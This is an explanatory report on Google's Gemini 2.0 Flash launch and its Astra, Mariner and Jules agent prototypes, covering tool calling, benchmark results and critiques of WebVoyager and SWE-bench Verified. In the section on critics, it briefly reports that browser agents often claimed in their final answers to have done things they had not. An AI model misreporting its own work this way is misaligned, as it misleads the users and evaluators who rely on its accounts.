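# Gemini 2.0 and Google DeepMind's "agentic era" announcements of December 2024

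## What Google released in December 2024, and how Gemini 2.0 Flash uses tools

Gemini is a family of large AI models built by Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The first generation, Gemini 1.0, came out in December 2023. On 11 December 2024 Google released the first member of the second generation, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, and presented it as a model "for the agentic era". Flash is Google's name for its lighter, faster and cheaper models. Google also showed three research prototypes, which it wanted to learn from and did not yet offer as products: Project Astra, a voice assistant that uses a phone's camera; Project Mariner, which operates a web browser; and Jules, which writes code.

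An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps by taking actions, not only by answering. In *Introducing Gemini 2.0*, Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, described agentic models as ones that understand more of the world around the user, think several steps ahead and "take action on your behalf, with your supervision". A news report from the same day, 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 2.0 with agentic focus, coming to Gemini app* (2024), describes agents as using reasoning, planning and memory to get something done for a person, without mentioning supervision. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, told The Verge that 2025 would be "the true start of the agent-based era", according to ETCentric's *Google Releases Gemini 2.0 in Shift Toward Agentic Era of AI*.

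### Who could use what that day

For most people the release was a chat model. Hassabis (2024), in the main text of *Introducing Gemini 2.0*, which he wrote with the laboratory's chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, divided access roughly like this:

- Any developer could send the model text, images, audio or video and get text back. The route was the Gemini API, the interface through which other programs send requests to the model.
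- Early-access partners could also get speech and images out of it.
- Users of the Gemini app, Google's chatbot, could pick a chat version from a menu on a computer or in a phone's browser. The phone app was to follow.
- Trusted testers, people outside the development team whom Google selects to try a system early, got the agent prototypes.

Paid subscribers to the app also got Deep Research, which explores a topic and compiles a report. It was probably the closest thing to an agent that the public could use that day. Google had also begun limited tests of Gemini 2.0 in AI Overviews, its generated search summaries, which Pichai said had a billion users.

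Google also announced some smaller projects, including tests of video game companions with the studio Supercell, on titles such as *Clash of Clans* and *Hay Day*, and early experiments in robotics. The game companions hardly fit Pichai's definition, because they followed the action on the screen and suggested what to do next but left the player to do it.

### How a tool call works

A language model produces text and cannot switch on a lamp or read today's news on its own. Tool use, or function calling, makes such tasks possible. The model writes a structured request, and a program carries it out and returns the result to the model. Google's *Function Calling with the Gemini API*, a developer guide from April 2025, gives a smart lamp example in which the user asks Gemini 2.0 Flash to turn the lights down to a romantic level.

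1. The developer describes a function to the model in advance. The description holds a name, a sentence on what the function does, and the values it needs: here a brightness from 0 to 100 and a colour temperature, which must be "daylight", "cool" or "warm".
2. The developer's program sends this description to the model together with the user's request.
3. The model returns a call instead of a sentence. It contains the name of the lamp function, a brightness of 25 and the colour "warm". The user mentioned neither value; the model derived both from the word "romantic".
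4. The program finds the call in the reply, reads out the two values and runs the function. The lamp changes, and the function hands back the new settings.
5. The program adds the call and its result to the conversation and sends everything to the model again. The model now either writes an answer for the user or produces another call.

Google states in the guide that the developer is responsible for running the function, so the developer's code controls the lamp, not the model. That code can refuse the model's call, record it, or stop and ask somebody before acting. Google advises developers to check with the user before running any call with serious consequences, such as placing an order. The developer can also force the model to produce a call every time, forbid calls altogether, or restrict it to a list of named functions. Google suggests keeping at most 10 to 20 tools active at once,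 since a longer list raises the risk that the model picks the wrong one.

A model becomes an agent when it repeats the loop enough times towards one goal. Mariner's clicks and Jules's file edits are actions of this general kind, with more supporting software.

Gemini 2.0 Flash's tool use was less new in December 2024 than the launch wording suggests. Google used "native tool use" to mean that it had trained the model to use tools, as Shrestha Basu Mallick and Korevec (2024) explained in *The next chapter of the Gemini era for developers*. That fits Google's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Model Card* (2025), a short report on the model's abilities, limits and safety results, which includes tool-use data in its list of training material. But older models could also call tools. Google's changelog for the Gemini API lists several calls in one reply by May 2024 and code execution by June 2024, both during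 the Gemini 1.5 generation. Google published no score at the launch that would show how much better 2.0 Flash was at calling functions than 1.5 Pro, the larger model of the previous generation.

### Search, code and chains of calls

The developer has to write, describe and run the lamp function. But Google supplies and runs Google Search and code execution, so the developer only has to switch them on in the request. Search lets the model bring in facts from after its training, which for Gemini 2.0 Flash ended in June 2024. Code execution lets it write a short program and use the output, which is a more reliable way to do arithmetic than predicting the digits.

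The model can run several searches in parallel and combine the results to answer a question that needs facts from different sources. Basu Mallick and Korevec wrote that this gives more accurate answers and that Search as a tool sends more traffic to publishers, but they gave no figures for either claim.

The model can also call a developer's own functions in parallel, as long as no call needs another's result. In Google's example, the user asks the model to turn the place into a party, and it returns three calls together to start the disco ball, put on music and dim the lights.

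Some tasks require function calls in a particular order. To report the temperature where the user is, the model must first find the location, then pass it to the weather function. Google calls this chaining "compositional function calling". The model can also chain functions in code. If asked to turn the lights on, wait ten seconds and turn them off, it can write a short Python program that calls the two lamp functions with a pause between them. Chaining is more important for agents than making independent calls, since nearly every task worth handing over has steps that depend on earlier ones. It also allows an early error to affect later steps. If the model gets the location wrong, it will report the weather for the wrong place, and the report will look normal.

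One example request in the guide uses all three kinds of tool. It asks the model to turn on the lights, find the largest prime palindrome under 100,000, and look up information on a Californian earthquake from the week of 5 December 2024. The lights need the developer's function, the palindrome needs code execution, and the earthquake needs Search. In April 2025, combining tools this way required the Multimodal Live API, a separate interface for streamed conversation, as did chaining calls. According to Google's log, developers could combine Search with code execution in one ordinary request from 20 May 2025, but could not combine built-in tools with their own functions until 18 March 2026.

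That last step mattered for routine work. *Combine Built-in Tools and Function Calling in the Gemini Interactions API* (2026) gives the example of an agent that finds a published security flaw and then has to file a ticket about it. Until that month, developers had to manage the handover between the search and the ticket system themselves, or do without the built-in tools. The basic loop has not changed. In the current edition of Google's guide, *Function calling with the Gemini API*, Gemini 3.8 Flash returns the name and arguments of a function for scheduling a meeting with Bob and Alice, and the developer's code then runs the function.

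### Images, speech and live conversation

Multimodal output means that the model itself produces images and speech as well as text. Previously, a language model usually passed a written description to a separate image generator. A single model can alternate text and pictures in one reply, such as a recipe with an image after each step. The user can also request changes to a picture over several turns, and the model works from the picture it has already made. *Experiment with Gemini 2.0 Flash native image generation* (Kampf and Brichtova, 2025) gives the example of a story that the model illustrates as it tells it.

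Speech output was "steerable", meaning that developers could control how the model spoke as well as what it said. Basu Mallick and Korevec listed eight voices and a range of languages and accents.

The Multimodal Live API supports real-time conversation. A program streams in audio, and video from a camera or screen, continuously, rather than sending a complete message and waiting for the reply. The software detects when somebody is speaking, and the user can interrupt the model mid-sentence. In April 2025, Google added the ability to resume a session up to 24 hours after losing the connection, and to compress the older part of a conversation so that it can continue past the earlier time limits.

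All of this was in the December announcement. In the model card of 15 April 2025, Google listed the output of Gemini 2.0 Flash as text, up to 8,192 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and called image output experimental. Google did not list speech there, although further down it described the Live API as offering voice in both directions. According to the log, the mismatch arose because Google by then ran live conversation on a separate version of the model, which was still in preview.

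So the card does not contradict the announcement, but it shows how much of the announcement was still a preview. General availability is the stage at which any customer can use a model in production, and the dates for each kind of output are far apart:

| Output | First open to any developer | Generally available in the Gemini API |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 11 December 2024, Gemini 2.0 Flash (experimental) | 5 February 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash |
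| Images | 12 March 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash (experimental) | 2 October 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
| Speech from a text | 20 May 2025, Gemini 2.5 models (preview) | 22 September 2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS |
| Live spoken conversation | 11 December 2024, Gemini 2.0 Flash (experimental) | 15 September 2026, Gemini 3.8 Live |

Only the text row has Gemini 2.0 Flash in its last column. When the model reached general availability, Google (2025) promised more kinds of output "in the coming months", and a companion post for developers, Google's *Gemini 2.0*, named images, audio and the Live API. Image output from 2.0 Flash got only as far as a preview, released on 7 May 2025. In *Create and edit images with Gemini 2.0 in preview*, Kampf (2025) reported that this version had better picture quality, more accurate lettering and fewer requests blocked by safety filters. Newer models then took over,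 and Google scheduled the 2.0 image versions for shutdown in November 2025 and shut down the 2.0 live model that December. The capabilities Google showed in 2024 did become ordinary product features, but speech took 21 months and several generations of models.

### Was it better than Gemini 1.5 Pro?

The main performance claim at the launch was that 2.0 Flash beat 1.5 Pro "on key benchmarks, at twice the speed". If true, that is a good result for a Flash model, since Pro was the larger and slower tier. (The comparison sometimes gets garbled. TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.0 explained* has the new model as twice as fast as 1.5 Flash, for which Google had claimed only similar response times.)

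TechTarget listed MMLU-Pro, HiddenMath and the code generation test Natural2Code among the benchmarks on which the new model did better. Google's April 2025 model card gives results for thirteen benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and HiddenMath. These results are for the generally available version, so they don't quite measure the model that Google released in December.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Difference |
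|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenMath | Unpublished competition mathematics | 52.0% | 63.5% | +11.5 |
| MMMU | College-level questions with images | 65.9% | 71.7% | +5.8 |
| SimpleQA | Factual recall without search | 24.9% | 29.9% | +5.0 |
| FACTS Grounding | Staying true to a given document | 80.0% | 84.6% | +4.6 |
| MATH | Hard mathematics problems | 86.5% | 90.9% | +4.4 |
| Bird-SQL | Turning questions into database queries | 54.4% | 58.7% | +4.3 |
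| Global MMLU (Lite) | General knowledge in 15 languages | 80.8% | 83.4% | +2.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder general knowledge | 75.8% | 77.6% | +1.8 |
| GPQA (diamond) | Expert-written science questions | 59.1% | 60.1% | +1.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | Writing Python code | 34.2% | 34.5% | +0.3 |
| EgoSchema | Video analysis | 71.2% | 71.1% | −0.1 |
| CoVoST2 | Speech translation (BLEU score) | 40.1 | 39.0 | −1.1 |
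| MRCR (1M) | Understanding of very long inputs | 82.6% | 70.5% | −12.1 |

Ten of the thirteen rows favour the newer model, so the claim holds as Google worded it. Some of those leads are small. The 0.3-point lead in coding is practically a tie, and Google gave no margins of error. The gain in mathematics is unmistakable. Google repeated "twice the speed" in the card but gave no timings to check it against.

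The MRCR result in the last row is harder to dismiss. The new model scored 12 points below 1.5 Pro and slightly below the 71.9% of 1.5 Flash, the model it replaced. Yet Hassabis had named long-context understanding among the improvements that made the new agents possible. The model accepts about a million tokens of input, and an agent can use much of that, because every page it opens and every result it receives is added to the conversation. Many agent tasks are far too short for this to matter, but for long ones a developer in early 2025 had some reason to stay with the older, slower 1.5 Pro.

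None of the thirteen tests has the model pursue a goal through a series of actions, and SimpleQA rules out search. Google wrote in the card that function calling had improved, but gave no number. The table is therefore only indirect evidence of how well 2.0 Flash works as an agent. It supports the claim that the model was somewhat better than 1.5 Pro in most respects, but the evidence on its skill as an agent comes from the separate results for Mariner and Jules. Google was more modest in the card than at the launch, recommending the model to users of 1.5 Pro who wanted "slightly better quality and real-time latency".

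### Release and retirement

Google had promised general availability for January 2025 and narrowly missed it. It removed the experimental label in the Gemini app on 30 January, as Android Authority's *Gemini 2.0 Flash is finally ready for prime time* (2025) noted, and released the version for developers on 5 February. Google announced the model's retirement on 18 February 2026 and shut it down on 1 June 2026, just under sixteen months after the developer release. Developers had for a while expected an earlier shutdown, and one asked in the forum thread *Gemini 2.0 flash discontinuation date* why the documentation no longer gave 31 March as the date. Google's current flagship is Gemini 4 Carbon, which Kavukcuoglu (2026) introduced in *Gemini 4 Carbon* on 28 October 2026 as the company's strongest model.

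## Project Astra and Project Mariner: agents that use a camera and a browser

### Project Astra

Google first showed Astra at its I/O developer conference in May 2024, and trusted testers had been using it on Android phones for some time before Gemini 2.0 arrived. A tester pointed the phone at something and asked about it aloud, and Astra used both the live video and the speech to answer by voice. In *Gemini 2.0 and Project Astra Make Google's AI Your Know-It-All Assistant*, Khan described it as an agent that "can see and analyze the world around you".

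According to the launch post by Pichai and his colleagues, the December 2024 version of Astra could call three tools: Google Search, Maps, and Lens, which identifies things in pictures. A tester who pointed the camera at a restaurant might need all three to recognise the place, check where it is and find reviews of the food. Astra was a borderline agent in 2024 because these tools only look things up, and the tester would still have to book the table.

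Astra could remember up to ten minutes of a session, so a user could ask about something the camera had passed minutes earlier, such as a set of keys on a shelf. It could also recall more of its past conversations with the same person than before, which Google presented as a way to personalise its answers. Google did not publish a test of either kind of memory.

The new version was also faster because of native audio understanding and streaming. Voice assistants traditionally ran three programs in a row, each of which added a delay. One turned speech into text, a language model answered the text, and another program read the answer aloud. A model with native audio understanding processes the sound directly, so it can skip the transcription and detect tone of voice, which a transcript loses. Streaming, as in the Live API, reduces the delay further because the model has already received most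 of a question by the time the speaker stops.

Google said that Astra could now understand language at about the latency of human conversation. It gave no figure, and the claim covered understanding speech but not replying to it. Rojas (2026), in *Google speeds up Gemini AI ahead of smart glasses launch*, later reported that Gemini 4 Live takes 0.39 seconds to produce its first sound, compared with 1.44 seconds for Gemini 3.8 Live. People usually leave a few tenths of a second between turns in conversation. The 2024 claim was therefore probably generous if it meant the whole exchange, and Google's voice models got close to that pace only in December 2026.

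Astra stayed a prototype, but Google moved its features into other products. In spring 2025, Google added camera and screen sharing to Gemini Live, the voice mode of the Gemini app. That September, it launched Search Live in the United States, which lets people talk with Search about what their camera shows.

Astra took longer to reach glasses. Google had said in December 2024 that a small group would soon test it on prototype glasses. Izadi (2026) announced in *See our intelligent eyewear lineup and pre-order your pair* that pre-orders for a finished product opened on 12 November 2026. Google set 10 December 2026 as the first day of sale. Warby Parker and Gentle Monster designed the frames, and Samsung did the engineering. The glasses have a 12-megapixel camera and hands-free access to Gemini. After trying them, Rutherford (2026) noted in *The first batch of Android XR smartglasses made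 me rethink my stance* that this first batch has no display. The wearer therefore depends on Gemini's voice, so delays in its replies matter more than on a phone. A separate model for the glasses translates speech in more than 70 languages, starting after about two seconds.

### How Mariner worked in a browser

Mariner was much more clearly an agent. It operated websites designed for people, with no special functions for a model to call.

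Google DeepMind's *Project Mariner*, a product page from 2025, divides the agent's work into observing, planning and acting. In one demonstration, the user wants to cook a family recipe but lacks some of the ingredients. Mariner finds the recipe in the user's Google Drive, notes the missing ingredients, and adds them to a basket at the grocery service Instacart.

Mariner repeats one cycle many times to complete such a task. It observes the page, including the pixels on the screen and the underlying text, code, images and forms. It plans the steps towards the goal and shows the user an outline of them. The model then chooses to click, type or scroll, and in the December 2024 version an experimental Chrome extension (a browser add-on) carried out the action. The action changes the page, so Mariner has to observe it again before choosing the next one. For example, if a search for basil brings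 up dried basil first, the agent needs to detect that before it clicks.

The user followed the agent's work in a chat sidebar and could type or speak to it, according to AI Agent Index's *Mariner*, an entry in a catalogue of agents kept at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The user could also add instructions, stop the agent or take over at any point.

He, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *WebVoyager*, had already written down the same cycle for an earlier browser agent of their own:

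- a(t) = M(c(t)): the model M chooses action a at step t from the context c, which holds the user's instruction and the observations and actions so far.
- o(t+1) = E(o(t), a(t)): the environment E, here the browser, turns the current page o and the action into the next page.

The cycle ends when the model gives an answer or reaches a step limit, which was 15 in their experiments. They also tested whether an agent needs to see the page. Their agent completed 59.1% of its tasks with screenshots and some text from the page, and 40.1% with text alone. The gap was wider on Booking.com, 43.2% against 2.3%, because calendars and similar controls are hard to follow as text. On the recipe site Allrecipes, the text-only version did slightly better, probably because small, dense print is hard to read from a picture. Mariner's use of both pixels and page elements fits these results.

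Google wrote at the launch that Mariner was "not always accurate and slow to complete tasks today", and predicted that this would improve rapidly. Mariner was slow because every click required a fresh look at the page and another run of the model. Errors also add up over many steps, so an agent that gets each step right 98% of the time and can't recover from a mistake will finish a 20-step task only about two times in three.

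### How WebVoyager measures a browser agent

WebVoyager is also the name of the benchmark that He and colleagues built to test their agent, and Google used it to test Mariner. It has 643 tasks on 15 live websites, including Amazon, Apple, BBC News, GitHub and Google Flights. One task is to find the price of a two-year protection plan for a PlayStation 4 on Amazon. Another is to find a place near a given postcode where a customer can pick up an iPad cover.

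He and colleagues adapted a few tasks from an older collection, Mind2Web, and had the language model GPT-4 Turbo write more in the same style. They then checked by hand that the tasks did not repeat each other and that the website held the answer. They left out websites that require a login or use a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that keeps programs out. WebVoyager therefore has no tasks like Google's recipe demonstration, which needs access to the user's Drive, or another that begins in the user's email, so Mariner's score does not measure how well it handles them.

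Each task is marked as completed or not, and the score is the share completed. It doesn't count how long the agent took or how many wrong turns it made. Only 22.3% of the tasks have a fixed set of right answers. The rest are open-ended, have many acceptable answers or depend on changing facts such as flight prices, so in the main experiment people judged them from the screenshots and the list of actions. When He and colleagues also tried GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, as an automatic judge, it agreed with the human verdict 85.3% of the time.

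### 83.5% or 90.5%?

Google reported in December 2024 that Mariner had scored 83.5% on WebVoyager "working as a single agent setup", and called this the best result so far. The AI Agent Index lists Mariner's score as 90.5%, without explaining the difference.

The higher figure belongs to a version of Mariner with tree search, as Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence WebVoyager*, show in a comparison of published results. In tree search an agent explores several possible continuations, compares them, and pursues the most promising. On WebVoyager this costs only time and computing power, because the tasks mostly involve finding things. It is less suited to ordinary use, where an agent cannot go back and unsend a message. The 83.5% is therefore probably the better guide to what a tester would have experienced. (The Index also lists 84% on ScreenSpot, a test of whether a model can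 locate the right button or field on a screen.)

Akkil and colleagues also list how each developer ran the test. For Mariner, three people judged every task and the majority decided, a more careful method than most other developers used. Google first removed some tasks as "obsolete", which is reasonable because websites change and a hotel search for January 2024 no longer works. But removing tasks makes the score hard to compare with others, and Google did not disclose how many it removed. The developers of Browser Use, another browser agent, removed 55 tasks as impossible, and Akkil and colleagues found that many of these were merely difficult. If Google had also removed 55 tasks, and Mariner would have failed them all, its score on the full set would be about 76% instead of 83.5%.

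### What critics found

The best-known criticism came four months after the launch, when Xue, Qi and colleagues published *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025). They suspected that many WebVoyager tasks hardly required browsing, so they built a simple agent that only searched Google, opened one of the results and looked for the answer there. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks.

Xue and colleagues then made a harder benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 websites. They graded the tasks by how many steps a person needed. The 83 easy tasks took up to five steps, the 143 medium ones took six to ten, and the 74 hard ones took eleven or more. The simple search agent solved only 22% of a sample from this set. They also ran six full browser agents on all 300 tasks, starting each agent on the right website and telling it not to use Google Search. At least two people judged every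 attempt.

Akkil and colleagues instead repaired WebVoyager itself. Two people reviewed all 643 tasks. About 15% asked for things that a model could know without browsing, such as the world record for the men's 100 metres, and more than 75 contained fixed dates that had passed or soon would. Some tasks said to "book" a hotel when the agent only needed to find one. The revised set has 535 tasks, names the website that the agent must use, and updates its dates automatically. They tested only OpenAI's Operator on it.

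| Agent | Developer's score on WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web (Xue and colleagues) | Revised WebVoyager (Akkil and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser Use | 89% | 30.0% | not tested |
| Operator | 87% | 61.3% | 68.6% |
| Project Mariner | 83.5% (90.5% with tree search) | not tested | not tested |
| Agent-E | 73.2% | 28.0% | not tested |

The drops are large and change the agents' ranking. Browser Use scored slightly higher than Operator by its own developers' count, but far lower on the harder test. Operator's results also varied widely by site, from 100% on Apple's to 35% on Booking.com. Akkil and most of the co-authors work for Emergence AI, whose Agent-E competes with Operator and Mariner. They did publish their tasks and scoring rules, so others can check the result.

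Neither group tested Mariner. Its score might not have fallen as far as the others, because part of the fall for Browser Use came from how its attempts were first judged. Google used human judges throughout, while Browser Use's developers relied on an automatic judge and had people recheck only the attempts it had not passed, so wrong passes stayed in the total. Xue and colleagues found that WebVoyager-style automatic judging agreed with people only 74% to 79% of the time on their tasks. The disagreements often arose because an agent claimed in its final answer to have done something it hadn't.

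WebVoyager has the advantage of using real websites, with their pop-ups, advertisements and redesigns, where many earlier tests used saved or simulated pages. A search shortcut isn't obviously cheating, since someone who wants the price of a protection plan won't care how the agent found it. Part of the drop on Online-Mind2Web reflects longer tasks and the instruction not to search, and Operator still scored 83.1% on the easy tasks.

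The 51% figure can help interpret Mariner's result. If a simple search could solve 51% of the tasks Google used, and Mariner solved all of those, then it also solved another 32.5% of the total, or about two thirds of the tasks that needed real browsing. If it failed some of the easy tasks, its share of the others was higher. This estimate is rough because the 51% comes from a sample of 100 tasks and Google used a different selection. But it suggests that Mariner could operate a website in late 2024, though less dependably than its 83.5% score implies.

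The WebVoyager benchmark has since lost most of its use for comparing the best agents. gentic.news' *Project Mariner* gives the top score as 97.1%, and by June 2026 Mariner was in twelfth place in *WebVoyager*, a ranking by the software company Steel. Browserbase, which worked with Google DeepMind, describes in *Training & evaluating browser agents* adding both WebVoyager and the harder Online-Mind2Web to the tools it used to help evaluate a later Gemini model.

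### From an extension to virtual machines

As an extension, Mariner worked in the user's open tab, so the user had to leave that tab alone and wait. In May 2025 Google moved the agent to virtual machines, which are simulated computers running in a data centre, and opened it to US subscribers of Google AI Ultra, its top plan. Google's *How to use Project Mariner* gives a limit of ten tasks at a time. Subscribers could watch each task live or read a written account of its steps. They could also show Mariner a task once and have it try to repeat the same steps later. Working in the background made Mariner's slowness less annoying, though it did not necessarily make any single task faster.

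While Google still called Mariner a research prototype, it was already using the technology in other products. In October 2025 it gave developers a preview of Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, a model for operating browsers. According to Google's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model*, versions of the model had been running Mariner and some features of AI Mode, the conversational part of Google Search.

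Google moved staff off the Mariner team in March 2026, according to Wired reporting cited in Android Authority's *Google quietly kills Project Mariner as the AI agent race shifts gears* (2026), and shut the service down on 4 May. APH Networks' *Google Closes Project Mariner, Web Browsing AI Shut Down Earlier This Week* (2026) reports that Google gave no advance warning. In its closing notice, Google told users that the technology had "voyaged to other Google products" and sent them to Gemini Agent for complex tasks, but gave no reason for the closure. Android Authority suggested two plausible reasons, the computing power an agent needs to process constant screenshots and the growing popularity of agents that work directly on files and code.

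### What the successors can do

Gemini Agent and AI Mode took over Mariner's abilities, according to TechYes' *Google project mariner shut down* (2026). Gemini Agent, part of the Gemini app, can archive a user's emails or help book a hotel.

Chrome's auto browse is the closest to the original idea. The user types what they want done, and Gemini works through the websites on Google's computers. Google launched it on desktop computers early in 2026 for its more expensive plans. Sood (2026), in *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades*, reported that it reached Android phones in the United States in August. On 3 December, Google extended it to the cheaper AI Plus plan in the United States and India. McNeal (2026), in *Chrome's auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*, reports that a Google vice president used it to fill in a school lottery form of more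 than ten pages for his daughter. This is one success, chosen by the company that sells the product, but such a form would have been difficult for the Mariner of 2024.

The widest release is the Gemini app's task mode. Google introduced it for paying subscribers in October 2026 and made it free five weeks later in the United States, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and India. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*, reports that it can sign in to websites with stored passwords and pay with a token that stands in for the card number. In most US states it can also telephone businesses. Google still warns that it makes mistakes and sometimes leaves the final click to the user. Google's workplace agent can write and run code and connect to Gmail, Slack and Microsoft 365, according to CBS News' *Google launches Gemini AI workplace agent that can write code*, so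 it often doesn't need to operate a web page.

Google is also trying to reduce how much agents need to click on the open web. In May 2026 Google (2026) presented WebMCP, a proposed standard that lets a website describe its functions to an agent, as a developer describes a smart lamp to Gemini. A travel site could offer a function that searches for flights, and the agent would call it instead of clicking through a calendar. This should be faster and more reliable than reading the screen, but it works only on sites whose owners adopt it. Booking.com, where Operator had completed 35% of its tasks, was among the first companies to experiment with it.

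## Jules: an agent that writes code

Jules was the most specialised of the three prototypes. It worked on GitHub, a website where many software developers store their code and track bug reports and requests for changes (called "issues"). On 11 December 2024 Google opened Jules to a select group of trusted testers, only for work in the programming languages Python and JavaScript.

### From an issue to a pull request

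Google's launch video shows Jules working on one issue, which InfoQ's *Google AI Agent Jules Aims at Helping Developers with Their GitHub-Based Workflows* describes in some detail. The issue concerns JAX, a Python library for numerical computing. JAX had recently gained two settings that control how hard its compiler works to save time and memory, but users had to edit their own code to change them. The developer wanted to set them from the command line. This was a feature request, but Jules would handle a bug report the same way.

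The developer gave Jules the description and asked it to add the two settings to one file, use them in a second, and mention the new feature in the changelog. Jules read this together with the relevant code and wrote a more detailed plan, which the developer could correct or approve. Jules then edited the files, showed the differences between the old and new code, and summarised what it had done.

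Jules could also package its edits as a pull request, GitHub's term for a proposed change. Other people can read and comment on a pull request, and the project doesn't change until somebody merges it. In Jules's workflow, the developer decided whether to merge, so a bad edit wasted a reviewer's time but did no further damage unless the reviewer missed it.

Google called Jules "asynchronous", meaning that a developer could hand it a task and do something else while it worked. Older coding assistants suggest the next few lines as a person types. According to Google's *FAQ*, users could turn on notifications to learn when a plan was ready or a task had finished. If a task failed, Jules retried it automatically before reporting the failure to the user.

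In the video, the developer had already decided which files to change and told Jules not to write any tests, so it doesn't show Jules working out a solution. InfoQ concluded that users would need a good idea of how to fix a bug before giving it to Jules.

### What SWE-bench Verified tests

In the launch post for developers, Basu Mallick and Korevec reported that a research agent combining Gemini 2.0 Flash with code execution tools scored 51.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. This agent was separate from Jules, for which the post gives no score. Google said it was still turning the research into products.

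SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, so 51.8% means the agent solved 259. Each problem comes from an issue that people have already fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix, and must change the code to resolve the issue. The changed code is then run against tests the agent can't see. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed, while the rest already pass and are rerun to check that the change hasn't broken anything else. The agent gets credit for a problem only if every test passes.

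"Verified" means that the benchmark is a cleaned-up version of an older set. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that some of the original problems were too vague or had tests that rejected correct answers. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500.

### Choosing among hundreds of attempts

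For each problem, Google's research agent generated hundreds of possible solutions and chose one using the project's existing unit tests (small programs that each check one part of the code) and Gemini's own evaluations. Basu Mallick and Korevec said the speed of 2.0 Flash made so many attempts practical.

An example with invented numbers shows why this can help so much. Suppose that each attempt has a 5% chance of being correct, independently of the others, and that the agent makes fifty:

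- Chance that at least one attempt is correct: 1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92
- Chance that the agent submits a correct one, if its selector finds one 60% of the time when there is one to find: 0.92 × 0.60 ≈ 0.55

The agent's success rate has risen from 5% to 55% without any improvement in the underlying model. The gain depends entirely on the selector, since picking one of the fifty attempts at random would bring the rate back to 5%. Extra attempts also stop helping fairly soon. With 300 attempts, at least one is almost certain to be correct, but the success rate rises only to 60% because the selector is no better than before.

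The assumption of independence is optimistic because all the attempts come from the same model reading the same issue. If it misunderstands the issue once, it will probably do so again. In an extreme case, the model might solve 10% of the problems on half its attempts and never solve the rest. Its average success rate per attempt would still be 5%, but fifty attempts would produce a correct solution for only about 10% of the problems, not 92%.

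Real results lie between these two cases. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a ranking by a company that tests models, breaks down scores by how long each task should take. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a later and larger model than 2.0 Flash, solved 73% of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes, 14% of those rated at one to four hours, and none of the three longest. Such a model gains most from repeated attempts on problems of medium difficulty, because it hardly needs them on the easy ones and may never produce a solution worth selecting on the hardest.

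Weak tests make it harder to select the right fix. A project's existing tests usually pass while the bug is still there, which is partly how the bug got into the project. They can therefore rule out a change that breaks something, but they often can't distinguish a real fix from a change that does nothing. The agent then has to rely on tests it writes or on the model's judgment, and the model may approve a wrong fix because of the same misreading that produced it. Hidden tests decided the final score, so these problems don't make the 51.8% false. But the score measures 2.0 Flash combined with a great deal of sampling and a selector, so a trusted tester who gave Jules one bug had little reason to expect the same success rate.

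### The benchmark in 2026

The setup around a model greatly affects these scores. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, another set of independent results, reports that models improved significantly in February 2026 after an upgrade to the surrounding software and the token limits. In Vals AI's deliberately plain setup, where the only tool is a command line, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 54.4%, slightly more than 2.0 Flash had scored with its hundreds of attempts.

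As of 1 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the top score in that ranking, 97.0%, so a result of 51.8% is now only of historical interest. Vals AI has since archived the benchmark because it no longer distinguishes between the best models.

OpenAI had already stopped reporting its own scores in February 2026, for two reasons. First, many of the tests were still faulty. Engineers examined 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one case, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. Second, models had been trained on the answers. The projects and their fixes are public, so both can easily end up in training data. When OpenAI gave Gemini 3 Flash only the identifier of one problem, the model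 reproduced details of the issue and the fix, including line numbers.

OpenAI competes with Google, but it was criticising a benchmark it had helped to create, and it found the same fault in its own GPT-5.2. OpenAI considered about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the set, extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. Yet a model that solves 97% of the set must have passed at least 67 of them. Either the audit overstated their difficulty, or the newer models had information that the issues left out.

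OpenAI didn't test Gemini 2.0 Flash for this, but the original benchmark came out in 2023 and the model's training data ran to June 2024, so some of the answers could have been in that data and helped it too.

### Public beta and full release

Google had promised to open Jules to more developers in early 2025, and did so in May. In *Build with Jules, your asynchronous coding agent*, Korevec (2025) announced a free public beta with no waiting list, wherever Gemini was available. Jules now ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It copied the project to a virtual machine in Google's cloud, so it could work on several tasks at once without using the developer's computer. According to Google's *Changelog* (2025), for each task it set up a new machine, installed the software the project needed, wrote tests, changed the code, ran the tests and opened a pull request. It also worked with more languages, including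 Go, Java and Rust.

The ability to run code was probably the most useful of these changes. An agent that runs a test and sees it fail has a specific failure to correct, whereas one that only edits text has to guess. Jules still had problems in its early weeks, and Google spent much of May fixing long waits, crashes and a faulty connection to GitHub. On 30 May it reported that it had cut the number of failure cases by two thirds, but it gave no starting figure, so the remaining failure rate is unknown.

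Jules left beta on 6 August 2025, with paid plans for people who wanted to run more tasks. Google's *Jules, our asynchronous coding agent, is now available for everyone* reports that thousands of developers used the beta for tens of thousands of tasks, "resulting in over 140,000 code improvements shared publicly". The changelog calls the same 140,000 "public commits", which are saved sets of changes that can be as small as one corrected typo. The number is good evidence that people used Jules, but not that its changes were improvements or that developers kept them.

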